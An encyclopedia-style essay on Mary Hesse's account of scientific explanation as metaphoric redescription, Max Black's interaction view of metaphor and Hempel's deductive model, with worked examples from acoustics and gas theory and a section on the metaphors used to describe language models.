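# Scientific explanation as metaphoric redescription, and theory-constitutive metaphors

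## What does it mean to explain something by a metaphor?

Scientific explanation as metaphoric redescription is the view that scientists explain something by describing it again in words from a different subject, as when a physicist describes a gas as a crowd of moving particles. The British philosopher of science Mary Hesse put the view forward in the 1960s. In 1979 the American philosopher Richard Boyd added the idea of a theory-constitutive metaphor, which states part of a theory for which scientists have no literal wording yet. Both argued against the widespread opinion that metaphors help scientists think and teach but have no part in the explanation itself.

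Physicists call sound a wave, a word they took from water, where the crests are visible. A struck bell vibrates and pushes on the air next to it, which sends a train of small compressions outward to the ear. In the seventeenth century, when acoustics was taking shape as a science, scholars complained that sound was hard to understand because it could not be seen. *Sound between water and light* (Van der Miesen, 2025) traces how images and analogies from the study of water and light entered early acoustics between 1660 and 1710.

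Calling sound a wave may explain something about it, or may only help people picture what they cannot see. Much of what is true of water waves is also true of sound. Both reflect, which accounts for echoes, and both bend around obstacles, so a person behind a wall is still audible. Two trains of waves can reinforce or cancel each other, which is why two tuning forks slightly out of tune produce a throbbing note. But some of what is true of water is false of sound. The water in a passing wave moves roughly in circles, while the air in a sound wave moves back and forth along the line of travel. Long swells on deep water outrun short ones, whereas high and low notes travel through air at practically the same speed. A sceptic will say that the explanation lies in sorting the true implications from the false ones, which is done with measurements and equations.

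### Metaphor, analogy and model

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphor* opens by defining a metaphor as a figurative rather than literal use of words. A literal use applies a word to the things it ordinarily covers. What counts as literal can change. Physicists now define a wave as any disturbance that travels in a certain way, and by that definition sound is literally a wave. Hesse kept the distinction between literal and metaphorical language but, as Botha notes, she considered it pragmatic, meaning that it depends on how people use the words.

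The target of a metaphor is the thing it describes, here sound. The source is the thing whose vocabulary people borrow, here waves on water. Max Black, whose theory of metaphor Hesse took up, called them the primary and secondary subjects, and Hesse called them the primary and secondary systems.

Metaphor should be distinguished from analogy and model. An analogy is a likeness between things of different kinds, one of which people already understand better than the other. Frigg (2023) points out in *Models and Theories* that the likeness between an atomic nucleus and a drop of water is therefore an analogy, but a son's likeness to his father is not. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993), who study how people reason, hold that an analogy chiefly carries over a system of relations. For example, compression relates to rarefaction in sound as crest relates to trough in water waves, but the wetness of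 water does not carry over. A model, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models* uses the term, is a representation of something that one wants to understand. The shallow tray of water that teachers use to show how waves reflect can serve as a model of sound.

Frigg usefully distinguishes metaphors, analogies and models. A metaphor consists of words, an analogy is a relation between two things, and a model is an object, real or imagined. The metaphor "sound is a wave" expresses the analogy that lets a tray of water serve as a model of sound.

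### Explanation as deduction

Whether a metaphor can explain something depends on what an explanation is. Hesse set out to revise the deductive model of explanation, which came mainly from the philosopher Carl Hempel. In *The Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) call the sentence that describes the thing to be explained the explanandum, and the sentences that account for it the explanans. In this model, to explain something is to deduce the explanandum from general laws and statements of particular conditions.

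Their example is a mercury thermometer. When someone plunges it into hot water, the column of mercury drops for a moment and then climbs quickly. The explanation runs as follows:

- Conditions: the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury, and someone puts it into hot water.
- Laws: glass and mercury expand when they warm up, mercury much more than glass, and heat takes time to pass through glass.
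- Explanandum: the column drops briefly and then rises.

When a mercury thermometer is put in hot water, the glass warms first and widens, leaving more room inside, so the mercury sinks. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass did. In general, conditions C₁, …, Cₖ and laws L₁, …, Lᵣ, together called the explanans, entail the explanandum E. Hempel and Oppenheim require that E follow logically from the explanans, that the deduction need at least one law, and that the explanans be testable and true. Anyone who had the explanans in time could therefore have predicted the event. Laws can be explained in the same way. Galileo's law of falling bodies, for example, follows from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, given the mass and radius of the earth.

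Hempel and Oppenheim had already considered whether pointing out a likeness is enough to explain something. The nineteenth-century logician W. S. Jevons thought that one explains shooting stars by showing that they are pieces of a comet. Hempel and Oppenheim replied that this explains nothing unless one also assumes the laws by which friction produces heat and light. By the same reasoning, "sound is like a wave" would be at best the start of an explanation until someone supplies the laws that govern pressure in air.

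Many explanations use words for things nobody can see, and the deductive model needs a way to get from those words to observations. The philosophers around Hempel and Rudolf Carnap, another leading logical empiricist, filled the gap with correspondence rules. These are statements that connect a theoretical term, such as "speed of a molecule", to terms whose application observation can settle. The theory of gases shows how they work. Suppose that a gas consists of N particles, each of mass m, flying about in a container of volume V. Newton's laws then give the pressure p that their impacts exert on the walls:

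pV = ⅓ N m⟨v²⟩

Here ⟨v²⟩ is the average of the squared speeds of the particles, which no thermometer or gauge displays. A correspondence rule ties it to the absolute temperature T, with k a fixed constant:

½ m⟨v²⟩ = (3/2) kT

Putting the rule into the equation gives pV = NkT, a law about pressure, volume and temperature that a student can check with a gauge and a thermometer. Some correspondence rules define a theoretical term outright, but as Frigg explains, most take a looser form.

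Comparing molecules to billiard balls seems to add nothing to this deduction. On the view Frigg describes, the balls are just a more familiar system that satisfies the same equations. We may therefore infer from balls to molecules only what follows from those equations. For example, the equations imply that a molecule, like a ball, bounces off a wall at the same angle at which it struck, but they imply nothing about the colours and numbers that balls also have.

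### Metaphors as aids to discovery and teaching

Carnap concluded in 1938 that a model has "no more than an aesthetic or didactic or at best heuristic value". A heuristic is an aid to a search that the searcher can drop once the search is over.

The fullest argument for this position is in Hempel (1965), in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science*. He takes the common comparison of an electric current with water in a pipe. For slow flow through a narrow pipe, the rate of flow Q is proportional to the difference in pressure between the two ends, and the current I in a wire is proportional to the difference in electric potential:

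Q = c(p₁ − p₂)

I = k(u₁ − u₂)

The laws for water flowing through a pipe and for electric current in a wire have the same form, and Hempel holds that the analogy consists only in this shared form. The match is limited, since the flow of water grows with the fourth power of the pipe's radius, while the current grows with the square of the wire's. To show that the two sets of laws match, a scientist must already have the laws for electric current, and with those she can explain the current's behaviour directly, without mentioning the pipe. Hempel therefore considers reliance on analogies in explanation "inessential".

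Hempel readily granted that analogies have other uses. An engineer can try out a costly system of water pumps on a cheap electric circuit. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleague Julian Bigelow had compared purposive movement in humans to a machine that corrects itself by feedback. Such machines can break down into wild oscillations, so the two asked whether people ever do. They found a counterpart in purpose tremor, a disorder in which a patient who reaches for an object overshoots it and then swings back and forth uncontrollably. The analogy gave them the idea of looking for such a disorder, but their evidence came from patients.

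Hempel was more critical of metaphors that come without laws. One attempt to explain telepathy held that separate minds share a common subconscious, like islands that join beneath the sea. The image is easy to grasp, but nobody can derive from it when telepathy should occur, so no observation could count against it. He called accounts of this kind pseudo-explanations.

The physicist N. R. Campbell claimed in 1920 that a theory without an analogy to known laws is worthless, and he built a toy theory to support this claim. It has four quantities, a, b, c and d, of which a and b are constant and c always equals d. Campbell stipulated that (c² + d²)a is the electrical resistance of a piece of pure metal and that cd/b is its absolute temperature. Dividing the resistance by the temperature gives 2ab, a constant, so the theory entails the real regularity that the resistance of a pure metal is proportional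 to its absolute temperature. Yet no scientist would take the theory seriously, and Campbell attributed this to its lack of an analogy.

Hempel agreed that the theory is worthless, but for a different reason. He thought its fault is that it entails nothing testable beyond the one law it was made to fit, whereas a good theory ties together many laws. To support this, he gave a second toy theory that is just as useless even though its formulas do resemble Ohm's law, the law of electric current given above. His reply is good, but it shows only that an analogy cannot rescue an empty theory, not that a rich theory could have done without one.

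The argument from pipes and wires also assumes that scientists can state the laws of the target without help from the source. They clearly can for electric current, because meters measure current and potential directly. This is less obvious for a new subject, where the borrowed words may be the only ones available. According to Frigg, Carnap and Hempel were indifferent because they wanted a clean logical reconstruction of a theory and left the question of how scientists arrive at one to psychology.

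Hempel also thought that a theory stated in borrowed vocabulary could be a literal claim rather than a mere comparison. When Lord Kelvin pictured molecules as nested metal spheres joined by springs, he was not claiming that matter contains springs. According to the kinetic theory, by contrast, a gas does consist of fast-moving molecules, with specified numbers, masses and times between collisions, and evidence can support or refute each of these claims. By this test, the wave theory of sound is a literal claim about air. A defender of metaphor in science then has to show that something metaphorical remains once a theory can be tested this way, or that the metaphor explained something before then.

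A moderate form of the view that metaphors are only aids still has supporters. Haack holds that metaphor is useful to scientific work but not essential to it. According to Bradie's *Explanation as metaphorical redescription* (1998), nobody disputes that scientists use metaphors to suggest hypotheses and communicate results, but there is disagreement about whether metaphors belong in the description of data and in explanations.

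### Black, Hesse and Boyd

The philosopher Max Black (1909–1988), who taught at Cornell University, claimed that the source and target of a metaphor act on each other to produce a meaning that no literal paraphrase fully replaces. This position is known as the interaction view. Godfrey Smith, in a thesis on theories of metaphor, reads Black as holding that both parts of a metaphorical statement change their meaning.

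Mary Hesse used Black's view of metaphor to revise the deductive model of explanation. She claimed that to explain something is to redescribe it in the vocabulary of a metaphor's source. IFILNOVA's *Mary B. Hesse (1924–2016)* (2025) describes her as a pivotal figure in twentieth-century philosophy of science, but she has had less attention than Hempel. Wesley Salmon's 1997 survey of theories of explanation left her out, as Rentetzi notes in *The metaphorical conception of scientific explanation* (2005).

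Richard Boyd claimed that some metaphors are part of a theory and let scientists refer to things they cannot yet define. His essay *Metaphor and theory change* (Boyd 2012, first published in 1979) starts from Black's work. In *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, Cummiskey (2010) later used Boyd's proposal as the basis for a theory of how scientific terms refer.

### Language models and four descriptions of them

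People who talk about artificial intelligence also borrow much of their vocabulary, which can be compared with a short literal account of how a language model works. A language model is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called parameters. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the function assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The kettle began to", a well-trained model gives a high probability to "boil" and a low one to "sing". To write a passage, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and runs the function again.

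Developers set the parameters by training. They run the model on a huge collection of text and, at each position, compute a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Gradient descent then changes the parameters so as to lower the loss. The gradient, written ∇L, records how fast the average loss L would change with a small change in each parameter. Writing θ for all the parameters and η for a small step size, each update is:

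θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

The name "gradient descent" is a metaphor that compares the algorithm to a walker who goes downhill by always stepping where the ground falls most steeply. Hempel would have approved of this sort of metaphor, because the equation contains everything that the image conveys.

Most developers then use reinforcement learning, another borrowed term, this one from the psychology of animal training. The model writes complete answers, and each receives a numerical score called a reward. The score may come from a second model fitted to human judgments of which answers are better, or from an automatic check, such as whether a computer program passes its tests. Further updates make high-scoring answers more probable. Afterward, the model still assigns probabilities to next tokens, but they are no longer simply estimates of how a document would continue.

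Borrowed words for this process have already misled people. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee et al., 2023) describes a meeting where computer scientists and lawyers kept misreading each other's terms. Researchers say that a model "memorizes" text when it can produce something very close to an example from its training data, and they have exact measures of this. An actor memorizes a script on purpose, whereas training treats the examples that a model ends up memorizing the same as the rest. Outsiders have also extended the word to imitating an artist's style, which those measures do not capture. Cooper and colleagues add that "objective" has a precise meaning in machine learning, a mathematical function used during training, while "goal" has no agreed technical definition.

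That last difference matters for how people describe the trained system as a whole. Four terms are in wide use. Calling a model an optimizer means that the model itself searches through possibilities for the one that scores best by some standard, which is a further claim than that its developers used optimization to train it. Calling it an agent describes it in the way we describe people and animals, as having goals and choosing actions to reach them. Calling it a simulator compares it to a program that runs a process forward from a starting point, so the characters who speak in its text are products of the simulation and distinct from the model itself. Calling it a stochastic parrot compares it to a bird that repeats human speech, and implies that it puts words together by probability ("stochastic" means governed by chance) without understanding them.

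## How does a metaphor change the way its subject is understood?

Calling a language model a parrot encourages listeners to notice some things about it and overlook others. Max Black tried to explain how metaphors do this in his 1955 essay *Metaphor* (printed in a Polish journal as *Metafora* in 1971), and he revised his account in *More about metaphor* (1977).

In one of Black's examples, "The chairman plowed through the discussion", only "plowed" is metaphorical. Black calls this word the focus of the metaphor and the literal remainder of the sentence the frame. In a different frame, such as "The farmer plowed through the clay", the same word is literal.

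### Substitution and comparison

According to the substitution view, a metaphor stands in for a literal expression with the same meaning. Someone who says "The chairman plowed through the discussion" could have said that he dealt ruthlessly with objections, and the listener has to work this out, as if solving a riddle. Black found versions of this view in a rhetoric textbook and in the Oxford dictionary.

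Supporters of the substitution view have to explain why people use metaphors instead of speaking literally. Sometimes the language has no convenient literal word. Black calls the use of an old word to fill such a gap catachresis, and he notes that when it succeeds, the new sense becomes literal. "Orange" may once have been borrowed from the fruit, but it now names the colour literally. In other cases a literal word is available. "Richard is a lion" supposedly means that Richard is brave, so the only remaining reason to use the metaphor is that readers enjoy it. If so, philosophers and scientists have little serious use for metaphors, which is close to what Carnap thought about models.

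The comparison view is a version of the substitution view in which a metaphor's literal equivalent is a statement of likeness. Schopenhauer called a geometrical proof a mousetrap. On the comparison view, he meant that a proof is like a mousetrap, because both offer a deceptive reward, lure the victim in gradually and end in a nasty surprise.

Black thought the comparison view of metaphor was too vague to explain much. Any two things are alike in countless ways, and the view gives no rule for deciding which similarities matter. For example, proofs and mousetraps are both human inventions, but nobody would think Schopenhauer meant this when he called a geometrical proof a mousetrap.

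Black also argued that a paraphrase loses something. According to Giuliani (2023), in *Max Black on metaphorical language*, he thought that a reader of a good metaphor senses which implications matter most, whereas a literal list presents them all as equally important. Mácha (2020), in *Analytické teorie metafory*, restates the point by treating the implications as an ordered set whose order the list destroys. This argument is not decisive, since a writer could rank the items on the list. Black's case against paraphrase is stronger if it rests on the fact that even a ranked list is finite, while a reader can keep finding implications in a metaphor.

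In 1977 Max Black conceded that the comparison view is partly right, because every metaphor rests on some analogy between its subjects and so implies a statement of likeness. He added that this statement is weaker than the metaphor, and that looking at a scene through blue spectacles is different from comparing it with something else.

### The interaction view

Black developed his interaction view from the work of the literary critic I. A. Richards, who had described a metaphor as two thoughts "active together" in a single word, whose meaning results from their interaction. Black wanted to make this description more precise, and he summed up his answer in five claims.

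In Black's account, a metaphorical statement has two subjects, the target and the source. "Man is a wolf" is about people but also brings in wolves. Black once described the target as, roughly, what the statement is "really" about. Mácha objects that this is circular, because what the statement is really about is the meaning that the two subjects are supposed to produce together. Simple examples like "Man is a wolf" avoid this problem because their nouns name both subjects.

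Black's second claim is that the source is a system rather than a single thing. When the poet Wallace Stevens wrote that society is a sea, the word "sea" evoked a network of relations, such as those between wind and waves or surface and depths.

Third, the speaker projects onto the target a set of linked statements about the source, which Black calls the implicative complex. In 1955 he called it a "system of associated commonplaces", meaning the things most members of a community believe about wolves, whether or not they are true. A metaphor may not even require belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we often rely on properties we only pretend the source has, as when we call someone a gorilla. Black also allowed a writer to supply a new implicative complex for a particular metaphor.

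Fourth, by applying these statements to the target, the speaker selects, emphasises, suppresses and organises its features. Someone who calls people wolves draws attention to how they prey on one another and away from how they nurse their sick. Giuliani stresses the organising. A listener who accepts the metaphor starts to sort human conduct into attack and defence, and may then explain it differently, for example by seeing a handshake as a truce.

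The fifth claim describes how the target and source interact. The target prompts the hearer to select some of the source's properties and construct a parallel set of statements that fits the target. This in turn causes parallel changes in the source. Black admitted that "interact" is also a metaphor, because the speaker and the hearer do the selecting and projecting.

### Marriage as a zero-sum game

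Black's most detailed example is "Marriage is a zero-sum game". He states the metaphor's implicative complex as three claims about games and matches each with a claim about marriage.

| The source: a zero-sum game | The target: marriage | Relation between the matched words |
|---|---|---|
| G1. A game is a contest | M1. A marriage is a sustained struggle | Similarity between "contest" and "struggle" |
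| G2. between two opponents | M2. between two contestants | Identity, or very nearly |
| G3. in which one player can win only at the other's expense | M3. in which one contestant gains rewards (power, money or satisfaction) only at the other's expense | Extension, since marital struggles seldom end in a clear victory |

Black lists two further relations that can hold between matched words. One is analogy. For example, a marriage counsellor might stand to a couple as a referee stands to two players. He calls the other metaphorical coupling, in which a further metaphor connects the words, as when a husband "scores points" by remembering an anniversary.

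Game theory, the mathematical study of such contests, shows what the metaphor suppresses. If u₁ and u₂ are the two players' payoffs, then in a zero-sum game every possible outcome satisfies

u₁ + u₂ = 0

When one player in a zero-sum game gains 3 units, the other loses exactly 3, so no outcome is good for both. If marriage worked this way, it couldn't include a home or a friendship that both people value. Black says we can take M1 to M3 literally, or almost so. Once they are written down, we can also ask whether they are true. M3, the claim that each spouse gains only at the other's expense, is false of any marriage that benefits both people.

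How much hearers get from the metaphor depends on what they know. Black adds three implications that would occur only to someone familiar with game theory. One is that it may be rational to play "maximin", which means choosing the move whose worst possible result is least bad. In a marriage, each spouse would then plan for the worst the other could do. The metaphor also conveys attitudes that no list of implications contains. Black remarks that a marriage that people can see as a game of skill and calculation "is not the kind made in heaven".

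He then gives an idealised account of the match between the two sets of statements. If the statements about games include Pa (a has the property P) and aRb (a stands in the relation R to b), the statements about marriage include P′a′ and a′R′b′, where each primed symbol is the counterpart of the unprimed one. For example, if a and b are the players and R is "wins only at the expense of", then a′ and b′ are the spouses and R′ is "gains rewards only at the expense of". The two sets are isomorphic, meaning that they have the same structure. In mathematics a single rule normally takes each item to its counterpart, but here the connections are a mixture of identity, similarity, extension and the rest.

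This led Black to a conclusion he had missed in 1955, that "every metaphor is the tip of a submerged model". He meant what he called analogue models, which reproduce the structure of a thing in another medium, as a clockwork planetarium reproduces the motions of the planets. Mácha agrees only in part, because an analogue model has to reproduce every relation in the original, while a metaphor has to match only some of them. Structure is also easy to tell from medium in the planetarium, where the order of the orbits is structure and the brass is medium, but it is much harder to say whether the hostility between players belongs to the structure of a game.

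### Strong metaphors

Black distinguishes strong metaphors from weak ones by their emphasis and resonance. A metaphor is emphatic to the degree that its author will accept no other words in its place, and resonant to the degree that readers can draw further implications from it. A strong metaphor is high in both. His example of a weak one comes from a letter in which Virginia Woolf compared her friend Lytton Strachey to a snake passing through golden rings and then wondered whether snakes do this, but did not expect him to dwell on what snakes are like.

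By 1977 Black preferred to present the interaction view as an account of how strong metaphors work. This narrows his disagreement with the substitution view, which may be right about decorative metaphors. Hempel could accept Black's whole account and still hold that the metaphors of science are weak, as "gradient descent" clearly is. Emphasis is also poor evidence that a metaphor is indispensable, because it depends on whether the author will accept a substitute, and an author may insist on a word even when a good substitute exists.

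In 1955 Black suggested that, for some strong metaphors, it is more illuminating to say that the metaphor "creates the similarity" than that it records one already there. This was the most disputed remark in the essay. The philosopher Haig Khatchadourian, who otherwise approved of the interaction view, asked how anyone could literally create a similarity by means of a metaphor.

Black answered by asking whether various things existed before people perceived them. The far side of the moon did, but there were no bankrupts before there were bankruptcy laws. He thought metaphor was most like the slow-motion appearance of a galloping horse, which depends on a human instrument but is part of the world once someone has seen it. But the example also supports his critics. If slow-motion film shows all four hooves off the ground at once, they left the ground in the same way before anyone had a camera.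 The film gave people a new view, but what they learned from it was already true. Black's more cautious statement, that the analogies behind a metaphor are "partly created, partly discovered", is easier to accept.

### Does the source change too?

The claim that the source changes along with the target is the hardest of the five to defend. In 1955 Black wrote that the metaphor makes the wolf "seem more human than he otherwise would", and that interaction shifts the meanings of words related to the metaphorical expression. By his own account, the remark about shifting meanings scandalised some readers. An obvious objection is that calling a man a wolf does not change how zoologists define "wolf". Black replied in 1977 that he had meant a shift in what the speaker and hearer understand by the words on that occasion.

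This answers the zoologists' objection, since the dictionary entry does not change. It is less clear what changes when the metaphor is used. Perhaps the hearer only sets aside the properties that do not fit people, such as the tail and the four legs. Mácha describes the change in the source this way in one place but elsewhere treats any adjustment of the source as optional. Black had already said that the hearer selects some of the source's properties, so if the hearer does no more than this, the claim of reciprocal change adds nothing.

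Alternatively, the hearer may come to think of wolves as cruel rather than merely hungry. But Black gives no reason to expect such a change from every metaphor, and his main example does not show one. The word "gain" takes on an extended sense there when applied to marriage, while G1 to G3 could appear unchanged in a game theory textbook. The psychologists Gentner and Wolff likewise take Black to be describing changes mainly in the target, and they report little agreement among researchers about how metaphors change what people know.

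A better argument comes from Black's discussion of what it is to think of one thing as another. He imagines asking a child to think of a straight line as a triangle that has collapsed until its top corner lies on its base. Two parallel lines rising from a base can likewise be thought of as a triangle whose top has "gone to infinity". A child who manages this has stretched the concept of a triangle, and Black thinks we must stretch "game" in the same way to apply it to marriage. On this account, the source word comes to cover more things, but our beliefs about ordinary triangles or games don't have to change. Science has lasting examples, such as the extension of "wave" to sound, but that change came from a long history of use rather than from a single metaphorical statement.

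Black's reply to his critics also invites the objection that, if only the speaker's meaning shifts, the words keep their ordinary meanings throughout and the speaker uses them to get something else across. In the same essay, Black called it misleading to suppose that someone who uses a metaphor says one thing and means another. This is consistent because he defines meaning broadly, as whatever a competent hearer grasps in responding adequately to a serious utterance. Those who reserve the word for what a sentence means in the language will not be persuaded, and in 1978 Donald Davidson denied that metaphors have any special meaning.

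So the reply clears up a misunderstanding but does not establish that the source always changes. The rest of the interaction view does not depend on that claim, since a hearer can project the implications of games onto marriage, and come to see marriage differently, without changing how they think about games.

### Black on models in science

Black turned to science in his essay "Models and Archetypes", in *Models and Metaphors* (1962). He was cautious about analogue models, such as a system of water pipes that represents an economy. A conclusion that holds for the pipes may not hold for the economy, so these models supply plausible hypotheses but not proof.

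Black thought more highly of theoretical models, in which scientists describe a poorly understood subject in the language of one they understand better, without having to build anything. Scientists can use such a model in two ways, which Black illustrates with James Clerk Maxwell's description of the electric field in terms of an incompressible fluid. A physicist may reason about the field as if it were a fluid, while treating the two as distinct. Or the physicist may think of the field as being such a fluid, which Black says "requires an identification typical of metaphor".

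According to Giuliani, Black counted Maxwell's fluid among the models that involve this identification. But Maxwell's own description of his method sounds more like reasoning "as if". In a passage quoted in *Maxwell, Hertz, and Boltzmann on Models* (2012), he recommends physical analogies as a way to obtain physical ideas "without adopting a physical theory". He uses "physical analogy" to mean a partial similarity between the laws of two sciences, which is very close to what Hempel meant by the term.

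The atom is a better example for Black. Ernest Rutherford pictured it as a small solar system, with electrons circling a nucleus, and Niels Bohr developed the picture. Black denied that this was an "imaginative dress" for equations physicists already had. They used the language of orbits to think about the atom, and they drew conclusions from it that nobody had planned. Under the known laws of electricity, an electron that really circled a nucleus would radiate away its energy and fall in. Physicists who took the orbits seriously had to deal with this, and Bohr did so by allowing only certain orbits. Hempel could reply that the picture was therefore a help to discovery. Black would answer that physicists were already using it to explain the atom's behaviour while still looking for the right laws.

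Black thought models and metaphors had much in common, but he still distinguished them. A listener needs only commonplaces about wolves to follow "man is a wolf", whereas the maker of a scientific model needs a worked-out theory of the source, and a source similar enough in structure to the target that inferences about one are worth trying on the other. Haack describes Black as holding that metaphors are too imprecise for science except as aids to discovery. That fits what he said about ordinary metaphors better than what he said about theoretical models, and by 1977 he included science among the fields in which a strong metaphor can give insight that nothing else supplies. Haack recounts that Mary Hesse had already argued against him in the 1960s that science cannot do without metaphors.

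## What did Hesse mean by calling explanation metaphoric redescription?

Hesse made this argument in "The Explanatory Function of Metaphor", a paper for a 1964 international congress on logic and the philosophy of science. She had studied mathematics and earned a doctorate in electron microscopy before turning to philosophy. A Portuguese translation of the paper appears in Hesse (2024), *Ensaios sobre o conhecimento científico*, a collection of her essays.

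Hesse argued that a theoretical explanation is a "metaphoric redescription of the domain of the explanandum". The domain of the explanandum is the part of the world that scientists want to explain, as they describe it before they have a theory. For a gas, this means the pressures, volumes and temperatures they measure. Ricoeur (1977) quotes Hesse's phrase in *The Rule of Metaphor* and uses it in his own theory of poetry.

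Hesse wanted to modify and supplement the deductive model of explanation, and she did not claim that every explanation is metaphorical. Explaining why this crow is black by saying that all crows are black involves no metaphor, and neither does explaining a machine by pointing to its gears. But she held that a theoretical explanation always introduces a new vocabulary. She also denied that metaphors explain anything by themselves. "Man is a wolf" describes people without explaining them. A metaphor becomes an explanation only if it meets further conditions, so she took Hempel and Oppenheim's requirements and asked how they apply when the explanans is a metaphor.

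Hesse accepted Black's view that source and target act on each other, but she did not accept, at least for science, his suggestion that a metaphor can create the similarity it expresses. If scientists could make any model fit any subject, no evidence could refute a model. Yet physicists gave up the idea that heat is a fluid called caloric, as well as the classical wave theory of light. She concluded that scientists must notice some likeness before they adopt a model. But they cannot replace the model with a list of likenesses, because while they are still working with it they do not know how far the comparison extends.

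### Redescribing a gas

Hesse mentions gases only in passing, as collections of massive particles in random motion, but they illustrate her idea well. When a gas is squeezed to half its volume at a constant temperature, its pressure doubles. To explain this, a physicist redescribes the gas as a swarm of tiny balls that obey Newton's laws, and works out how they would push on the walls of a cubic box with edges of length L.

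- A ball of mass m moves towards a wall at speed vₓ and bounces back at the same speed, so its momentum changes by 2mvₓ.
- Before it hits that wall again it has to cross the box and return, a distance of 2L, which takes a time of 2L/vₓ.
- The average force on the wall is the change in momentum divided by this time, which is mvₓ²/L.
- Pressure is force divided by area, and the wall has area L². The ball therefore adds mvₓ²/V to the pressure, where V = L³ is the volume of the box.
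- With N balls, pV = Nm⟨vₓ²⟩.
- The balls favour none of the three directions in space, so ⟨vₓ²⟩ is a third of ⟨v²⟩.

The result is the equation of the kinetic theory:

pV = ⅓ N m⟨v²⟩

Every step relies on something true of balls, such as that they have mass and rebound. Once the physicist thinks of pressure as particles hitting a wall, it is easy to see why squeezing the gas raises the pressure. In half the space, the particles hit each patch of wall twice as often.

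Setting ½m⟨v²⟩ equal to (3/2)kT turns this into the gas law, pV = NkT, and means that particles move faster in a hotter gas. In carbon dioxide at 300 K, roughly the temperature of a warm room, a typical molecule moves at about 410 metres per second.

*Idealizations and analogies* (2021) classifies the ideal gas model, whose imaginary particles have no size and exert no forces on each other, as what Hesse calls a material analogy. In a material analogy, two things are alike in what they consist of or do. In a formal analogy, such as Hempel's between water in a pipe and current in a wire, only their equations have the same form. Hempel could do without the water analogy because meters measure current directly, but nobody in the mid-nineteenth century could measure the speed of a molecule.

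### Explanations that correct what they explain

In the deductive model, the explanans must entail the explanandum. Hesse, following Paul Feyerabend and other critics, replied that in science it seldom does so exactly. Hempel and Oppenheim's own example of Galileo's law illustrates this. The law gives falling bodies a constant acceleration, but by Newton's law of gravitation the acceleration grows as a body gets closer to the earth, by about three parts in 100,000 over a fall of 100 metres. Strictly speaking, Newton's theory contradicts the law it is supposed to explain.

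According to Hesse, a scientific explanation often entails a slightly different description, D′, rather than D, the accepted description of what scientists want to explain. For the explanation to be acceptable, scientists must also come to regard D′ as a better description than D. They may do so because more accurate experiments support D′, because it agrees better with other laws, or because they find fault with the way they arrived at D.

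For example, let D be the gas law pV = nRT, which is pV = NkT written for n moles of gas, where R is the gas constant. D follows exactly from the picture of particles without size or mutual forces, so it needs no correction at this stage. But real balls take up room, and in 1873 the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals modelled the particles as having size and attracting one another.

The particles' size reduces the space in which they can move. The centres of two balls of diameter d cannot come closer than d, so each ball is surrounded by a sphere, eight times its own volume, that the centre of another ball cannot enter. Each restriction applies to a pair of balls, so the available space falls by half that amount, or four times the ball's volume, for each ball. The constant b is this loss per mole.

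Attraction lowers the pressure. A particle about to hit the wall has neighbours behind it and none in front, and their pull softens the blow. This pull grows with the density of the gas, and so does the number of particles near the wall. The drop in pressure therefore grows with the square of the density, and a constant a gives its strength. Together the two corrections give the van der Waals equation:

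p = nRT/(V − nb) − an²/V²

For one mole of carbon dioxide in one litre at 300 K, RT is 24.94 litre-bars, so the ideal law gives a pressure of 24.9 bar. The constants for carbon dioxide are b = 0.0427 litres per mole and a = 3.64 bar litres² per mole². The corrected pressure is

p = 24.94/(1 − 0.0427) − 3.64 = 26.05 − 3.64 ≈ 22.4 bar

The actual pressure is about 22 bar, so the correction removes most of the error. Chemists had to get a and b from measurements on carbon dioxide, usually at its critical point, above which gas and liquid are no longer distinct. But they did not fit the constants to this particular pressure.

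In Hesse's terms, the van der Waals equation is D′. Physicists who adopted it explained the old law and also concluded that the law had described real gases inaccurately. Hesse saw a parallel with the interaction view, in which a metaphor changes how people describe its target.

Only one of van der Waals's two corrections comes from billiard balls. They have size, which the first derivation ignored, but they do not attract one another. Van der Waals took attraction from the study of liquids, where forces between particles account for surface tension. He was now building up a source from several others rather than exploring a fixed one. Hesse allows scientists to modify a model, but the more freely they modify it, the less their findings can be credited to the original metaphor.

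Hesse says that the theory has an "approximate fit" to the facts, and that logic alone cannot decide whether the fit is good enough. At ordinary atmospheric pressure the ideal gas law is wrong by only about half a per cent for carbon dioxide, so a chemist may well keep using it. At 25 bar the error is over 10 per cent. Whether that error matters depends on the accuracy of the instruments, the purpose and how coherent the rest of the theory is.

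Hempel had an answer to this argument. He noted in 1965 that Newton's theory does not strictly entail Galileo's law, but he was content to say that it entails a law very close to it. Hesse agrees that E entails D′. She thinks that approximation refutes the deductive model only for those who treat D as a fixed description that no theory may revise. Their disagreement here is therefore small, and it does not yet involve metaphor. Van der Waals's equation would correct the ideal gas law just as well if every word in his account were literal.

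### One language instead of two

Hesse's second argument against the deductive model involves metaphor more directly. Hempel and Carnap put "molecule" in a theoretical language and "temperature" in an observation language, and connected the two with correspondence rules. Hesse objects that physicists cannot deduce these rules from the laws about molecules. Newton's laws imply nothing about a thermometer without a rule that links its reading to the particles' motion. It is then unclear whether the rule is a definition or a factual claim, and how "molecule" gets its meaning.

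Hesse had already criticised this view in 1958 as the "dictionary theory", according to which scientists translate observations into theory as if from one language into another. She argued that an observation can test a theory only if its description depends at least partly on that theory.

In Hesse's alternative, the only language is the observation language, which keeps growing through metaphor as any natural language does. People learn "particle" and "collision" from things like marbles and then extend the words to gases, so nobody has to give the words a meaning from scratch. Botha (1986), in *Metaphorical Models and Scientific Realism*, thinks Hesse's use of Black matters mainly because it changes the standard account of theorising and makes the line between observation and theory relative.

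Hesse's account explains how the word "particle" gets its meaning better than it explains how molecular speeds relate to temperature. To calculate a thermometer reading from molecular speeds, a physicist still needs the equation ½m⟨v²⟩ = (3/2)kT. That equation functions as a correspondence rule even if we call it part of a redescription, and the metaphor does not supply the value of k. Hesse admitted that philosophers were far from understanding how people introduce and apply metaphors, but she thought it was progress to see the meaning of theoretical words as one case of that general problem.

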